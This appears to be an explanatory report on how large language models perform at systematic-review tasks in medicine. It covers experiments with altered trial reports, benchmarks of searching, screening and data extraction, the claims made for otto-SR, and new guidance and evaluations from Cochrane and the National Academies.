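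Many of the models also wrote out their reasoning. When the models were given the reports, up to 80% of their answers about poisons contained no sign that anything was wrong. One model's response stated that cocaine would never be part of HIV treatment and called the article's reliability into question. Another model's response described a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. A third model calculated the difference between "ladder %" and "standard %" without flagging a problem.

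Mo and colleagues examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5 to see how this happens. They trained a simple classifier to tell medical treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal representation of each word, then applied it to the word "toaster" throughout a set of altered trial reports. The classifier labeled "toaster" an object at the first mention and consistently labeled it a treatment after about six. When they scattered "toaster" through random sentences from other trials, the full shift did not occur, so medical language alone was not enough to cause it. This was a case study of one word in one fairly small model.

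The authors tried two remedies on two small models, with little effect. In the first, a separate model flagged implausible evidence, and the authors added its warning to the prompt. In the second, the model answered from memory, then saw that answer beside the reports. With both remedies, the models' reasoning showed more signs of awareness and they answered "uncertain" slightly more often, but they still tended to follow the reports. The authors concluded that a real solution probably requires changes in training.

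### What absurd trials reveal about real reviews

Mo and colleagues write that following the supplied text is generally desirable, and that it is unclear where the boundary with safety should lie. High adherence is arguably right for a made-up word like "blirbex", because the name of a new drug would also be absent from a model's training data. A review tool that doubted every unfamiliar name would be useless for the trials that reviewers most need to add.

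The wording of the task also matters. Many of the questions begin "Given these studies", and "lower" correctly describes what those studies report, regardless of what they claim to have tested. A person sitting an exam might give the same answer and assume that the examiner had a reason. This defence of the answer is weaker for the sceptical prompt, and weaker still when members of the public ask what to take.

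Review teams will not encounter a trial of injected bowling balls, and screeners would exclude one if they did. Swapping one medical treatment for another is more realistic, because a search tool can retrieve a trial of the wrong drug and a damaged table can put a result under the wrong heading. Fraudulent trials are a more serious case. They are designed to look plausible, so a model that fails to flag mustard gas is unlikely to flag them. Even a future model that rejected every poison in the test might still accept a well-made forgery.

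Ha and colleagues, a separate group, found a similar problem with less outlandish material. All the models they tested failed to reject factually incorrect evidence and worked it into coherent but false conclusions. A review team therefore still needs someone to judge each trial's credibility before a model combines the results, a check that patients don't get when they ask a chatbot with web search.

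### Wallace's talks and co-authored articles

Wallace's public statements are more hopeful than these experiments might suggest. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Helping physicians make sense of medical evidence with Large Language Models*, he described LLMs as a promising "interface to unstructured evidence", meaning trial reports and patient notes that exist only as prose. The main challenge he named was ensuring that outputs are "factually accurate and faithful to source material".

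Faithfulness to the source and accuracy are separate requirements, and both experiments concern outputs that can meet the first without meeting the second. A summary that repeats an abstract's spun conclusion gives a false idea of the trial, and an answer that follows the altered reports wrongly credits heroin with lowering blood pressure.

*Leveraging Generative AI for Clinical Evidence Synthesis Needs to Ensure Trustworthiness* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier article that Wallace wrote with 13 others, is mostly about whether outputs are faithful to their sources. Zhang, Jin and colleagues distinguished outputs that contradict the source from outputs that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Neither category includes a faithful copy of a misleading source. They also worried that models would rely on their training and neglect the supplied text, and they recommended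 retrieving documents for the model to work from. The models in the 2026 experiment were given documents and made the opposite error, setting aside sound knowledge in favour of a bad text.

Zhang and colleagues advised against handing a whole review to a single model, because errors in searching, screening and appraisal carry over into the conclusion and are hard to find afterwards. If four steps each handled 95% of the studies correctly, and the errors were independent, only 81% of the studies would be handled correctly at all four. They also warned about paywalls. A model that has to summarize ten studies but can open only eight may fill the gap with speculation.

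The third statement is a 13-author summary of a meeting on nutrition research, so not every view in it is necessarily Wallace's. In *Artificial intelligence in food and nutrition evidence*, Bailey, MacFarlane and colleagues (2024) describe Trialstreamer, a database that Wallace helped to build. Every day it checks PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for new RCTs, extracts their PICO details and sample sizes, and makes some of the judgements in a risk of bias assessment. The next version was meant to write Cochrane-style reviews with meta-analyses. In the same passage, Bailey and colleagues warn that machine-written summaries may, "or even often", contain fabrications in their conclusions. They insist on human judgement in selecting the studies, assessing the risk of bias and grading the certainty of the evidence.

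Bailey and colleagues feared that people would use AI to produce poor reviews quickly, as four of the interviewed experts had predicted. They also cited an estimate that the literature already contains hundreds of thousands of "zombie" trials, which are fake or fatally flawed. If that estimate is even close to right, the counterfactual experiment looks less artificial.

All of this work raises the question of how to test review tools. Wallace had a ten-minute slot on "Evaluation Frameworks for AI" on 1 May 2026 in the National Academies' webinar series *Finding What Works in Health Care* (2026), held for the committee that is updating standards for systematic reviews. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that automatic scores for summaries agree only weakly with experts' judgements, and wanted the scores to supplement expert assessment, not replace it.

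Bailey and colleagues list three ways to measure whether a tool is correct: comparing its output with the decisions of human reviewers, comparing it with reviews so well established that further trials should not change their findings, and running the tool on simulated literature in which the true effect is known. At the time, researchers had used only the first, which assumes that the humans are right. The cancer specialists' 0.71 points show that humans can be wrong in the same direction as the models, and a tool that copied them perfectly would repeat their error.

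## What tests of review tools and new rules show, 2025 to 2026

### Searching and sorting studies

Searching is one of the tasks the experts hoped in 2023 to share with a model, but tools have mostly done badly at it in tests. Gaelen Adam, one of the 16 interviewees of 2023, summarized the results in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (2026) for the National Academies on 1 May 2026, the day of Wallace's ten-minute slot. The figures come from a living review of automation tools for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The review's last search for studies was in October 2025.

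They compared each tool's search with one that people had designed, measuring recall (the share of all relevant studies that a search finds) and precision (the share of its results that are relevant). Across 18 studies of 22 tools, median recall was 17% and median precision 7%. For a question with 20 relevant trials, a tool with those values would find three or four, and a reviewer would read about 14 records for each one found. Low precision only adds reading time, but a trial that the search misses usually stays out of the review.

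Recall ranged from 0% to 97% and precision from 0% to 94%, so the medians do not describe the best tools. It is hard to predict where in those ranges a search on a new question will fall. Adam noted that people can evaluate automated searches only in retrospect, against studies they already know about.

Tools that classify a study's design, such as those that recognize RCTs, did far better. In seven studies, median recall was 98% and median precision 92%, although precision was as low as 4% in one case. Classifying a study's design is easier because the tool is given the record and authors usually state the design. Cochrane has used machine learning to identify RCTs since 2016.

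### The case for otto-SR

The developers of otto-SR, a workflow that uses LLMs to screen studies, extract data and assess risk of bias, make the boldest claims for automation. They first described it in a June 2025 preprint, later revised, titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. In a May 2026 conference abstract of the same title, Christian Cao credited it with "superhuman performance" in a comparison with human researchers who had graduate-level training.

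| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept in screening (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible records rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy of data extraction | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Otto-SR would miss about three of every 100 eligible studies, and the human researchers would miss about 18. The screening test used 32,357 records from five reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points from seven. Otto-SR's risk of bias judgements agreed closely with the reference standard for RCTs (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

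The makers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews. Cao reports that this took two days and estimates that people would have needed about 12 work-years. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two results became statistically significant and one lost significance. If the system performs this well elsewhere, reviews would not have to go years without an update.

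Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, so the Cochrane authors may not have missed all of them. Two people also verified the outputs before the final meta-analyses, so those results reflect human checking as well as the software's work. In a Nature story that Price (2025) excerpted in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, Justin Clark objected that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". Clark, who led the review of 19 studies that found little evidence of time savings, said the missing tasks were designing the review, searching, assessing risk of bias, analysis and writing. The makers have since added risk-of-bias assessment, but they still had not tested searching, which other tools do badly.

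UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* lists GPT-4.1 among the system's models, so the scores reflect early-2025 technology. It also describes the tool as still unreleased in 2026.

*The 52.7% Problem*, a June 2026 blog post, describes a newer and harder test of study selection. The MetaSyn benchmark combines 442 expert reviews with about 140,000 articles, including studies that seem to fit a review's criteria but don't. The post calls models "alarmingly unreliable" at picking the right studies. This second-hand account doesn't necessarily conflict with otto-SR's scores. Most records in an ordinary search are plainly irrelevant, so a screener can reach 98% specificity mainly by rejecting those.

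### Data extraction

The best controlled evidence on extraction comes from six reviews that were already under way. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies. One had Claude extract the data and a person verify them, and the other used only people. The adjudicators who judged the errors did not know which method had produced them.

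| | Claude plus a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The confidence intervals for major errors overlap, so the safest reading is that the assisted method produced no more major errors than people did. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or nearly 14 hours for a review of 20 trials if the saving were the same for each. It saved time even with a person checking, although one interviewee had feared that checking would use up the time saved. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledged that time was hard to track. They used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024.

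Smaller studies are less consistent. In a randomized crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, assistance saved an average of 7.9 minutes on a task that took about half an hour. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 saved. The trial included only 20 extractions, all of them accurate with or without the model. A health economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, found that AI-assisted extraction was only 73% accurate on average and that a quarter of the cost data were wrong. Costs may be harder to extract than clinical results because papers report them in different currencies, years and units.

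Cochrane's editor-in-chief, who took the post in March 2026, writes in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that screening and extraction tools have so far made each review take longer than manual work, because both the tool and its operator need long training. This can be true even if a tool saves time on each study. If a team spent 20 hours learning a tool that saved 41 minutes per study, it would not recover that time until the 30th study, and the Cochrane review of myo-inositol included only seven.

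The editor would rather have AI help build shared databases, such as one of all malaria treatment studies. People would verify each database once and many review teams could use it, which would spread the work of training and checking over many reviews.

### Reaching the same conclusions as Cochrane

Mo and colleagues took their questions about false treatments from MedEvidence, a test set designed to show whether models can reach reviewers' conclusions from the same studies. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* reports results for 25 models on the test set's 284 questions, which come from 100 Cochrane reviews. Models could give any of the four answers that Mo and colleagues allowed, or say that there were not enough data.

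DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Clinicians also answered questions in limited time, and the best scored under 75%, so a fair target for a model working quickly is well below 100%. Both models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and their scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

One question was whether more patients survive when bystanders giving CPR press on the chest continuously or when they pause to give rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, and a model answered "no difference". But Cochrane's reviewers had pooled the trials and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Pooling can give a clear result even when each trial is too small to do so alone. A tool that extracted the numbers and passed them to statistical software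 would avoid this mistake.

Software would not have helped with another question, about when people with HIV and a fungal infection should start antiretroviral drugs. One trial found a higher risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction with early treatment, while the other found no significant difference. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received.

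All the models were least accurate when the correct answer was "uncertain". They also did worse with longer inputs, and extra medical training did not help. When the researchers told the models to summarize each study's design and grade its evidence, the lack of scepticism persisted, much as it did in the experiments on spin and false treatments.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% when none did. DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study agreed, so the gap may partly reflect its misreading of individual trials. The models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts for the rest, while Cochrane's reviewers could read the full papers.

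### Can readers trust the tests?

Many evaluations of review tools omit details readers need to trust their scores. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies published up to December 2025, covering 440 tests of LLMs on review tasks (*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, June 2026). In all but one of the tests (99.8%), the researchers did not report locking the test set before they refined their prompts.

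If a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 500 abstracts and publishes the best score, part of that score is luck, because the winning prompt happens to suit those abstracts. Locking the test set means choosing the prompt on other data first. Some teams may have done this without reporting it, but readers can't tell.

Reporting averaged 0.52 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for details of the model and only 0.12 for information about a protocol. The researchers claimed better performance than a comparator in 64.8% of the tests and readiness for practical use in 47.5%, though they nearly always qualified the claim of readiness.

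Time savings are a main reason to use these tools, yet few researchers measure them. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (March 2026), Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues found 222 evaluations published since 2021, only nine of which reported effects on time or workload. None compared LLMs with older machine-learning tools such as those Wallace helped to build.

### The fear of more bad reviews

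Cochrane has warned that tools which fall short on rigour, transparency and replicability risk "a surge in unreliable, biased and low-quality reviews", a concern shared by some of the experts interviewed in 2023. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, from early 2026, reports that more reviews now use generative tools, though so far not in the most prestigious journals.

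A warning and a rise in use do not show that reviews have become worse. A sharp rise in published reviews would not show this either, because faster tools would also let careful teams publish more. In a proper test, assessors would grade reviews from before and after the tools arrived, without knowing which were which, and check whether the references exist.

### Responsibility and the RAISE guidance

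In the November 2025 position statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, Flemyng and colleagues make authors responsible for their reviews and require them to report any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. Authors must name the tool, its version and the date, justify using it and disclose any interest they have in it. They don't usually have to declare AI help with spelling or grammar.

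The statement acknowledges that human reviewers also make mistakes. When one person screens abstracts alone, as often happens in rapid reviews, the estimated risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could act as a second screener.

The four organizations support a separate set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Iain Marshall, who co-wrote the 2023 interview study, also co-wrote RAISE. Farhad Shokraneh, a systematic review researcher, told The New Republic that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it".

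New RAISE guidance from March 2026 partly addresses this objection by rating uses of AI task by task. A team may use an AI agent to explore the literature but not to run the formal search, and a person must check any protocol that a chatbot drafts. For some other uses, the team must first show that the tool works in the team's own review. Cochrane has published extracts of the guidance.

That last requirement is hard to meet in a small review. If a screening tool finds all 20 relevant studies in a trial run, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is still only 83%. The tool would have to find 72 out of 72 to show that its sensitivity is above 95%. The 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR reproduced originally included only 64 studies in total. Most teams will therefore depend on evidence from other people's reviews.

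### Cochrane's trial of two tools

Cochrane is gathering such evidence in a study called CESAR. It chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and stresses that this is not an endorsement. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. Anna Noel-Storr, who was interviewed in 2023 and co-wrote the position statement, also co-wrote the protocol.

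The researchers will compare human work with partly and fully automated work in screening abstracts, screening full papers and extracting data for 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. They can drop a tool that performs badly and add a new one without restarting the study, as some drug trials did during the COVID-19 pandemic. They will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the results stay the same.

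Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that the field has no agreed standard for "good enough" performance. The researchers based their thresholds partly on a survey of what people expect from AI in evidence synthesis. A tool fails if its score is below the first figure in the table, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below the second figure.

| Measure | Minimum score | Minimum for the upper end of the interval |
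|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | 90% | 98% |

In the earlier extraction study, Claude with a human check had a sensitivity of 89.4% and people alone had 86.5%. Neither would meet these standards if CESAR calculates sensitivity in the same way, so people seem to expect more of AI than human reviewers achieve.

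The CESAR researchers also plan to trace how a tool's errors affect the meta-analyses and the ratings of certainty, an effect that Gartlehner says no study has yet quantified. Accuracy scores don't show this, because a tool might miss a tenth of the data without changing a review's conclusion, or reverse the conclusion by misreading one number.

Commercial interests complicate the work. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner disclosed that RTI International, one of his employers, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal ties to either tool. Retraction Watch's *Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it for conflicts* reports that a Cochrane journal invited Nested Knowledge's staff to write about their own software, published the paper and then retracted it over conflicts of interest. They had declared their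 shares in the company.

Cochrane aimed to have interim analyses by the middle of 2026 and results later in the year.

### The National Academies' new standards

A National Academies committee is revising the standards for systematic reviews that the Academies issued in 2011, long before LLMs. Its remit includes the "appropriate use and human oversight of AI" and how to balance speed with rigour. Tianjing Li, another of the 2023 interviewees, is a member. The Academies listed the revision as in progress shortly before a committee meeting in December 2025, and the committee was still hearing from outside speakers at webinars the following spring. Li introduced one on 27 April 2026, at which Gartlehner presented CESAR and the makers of both tools described their products.
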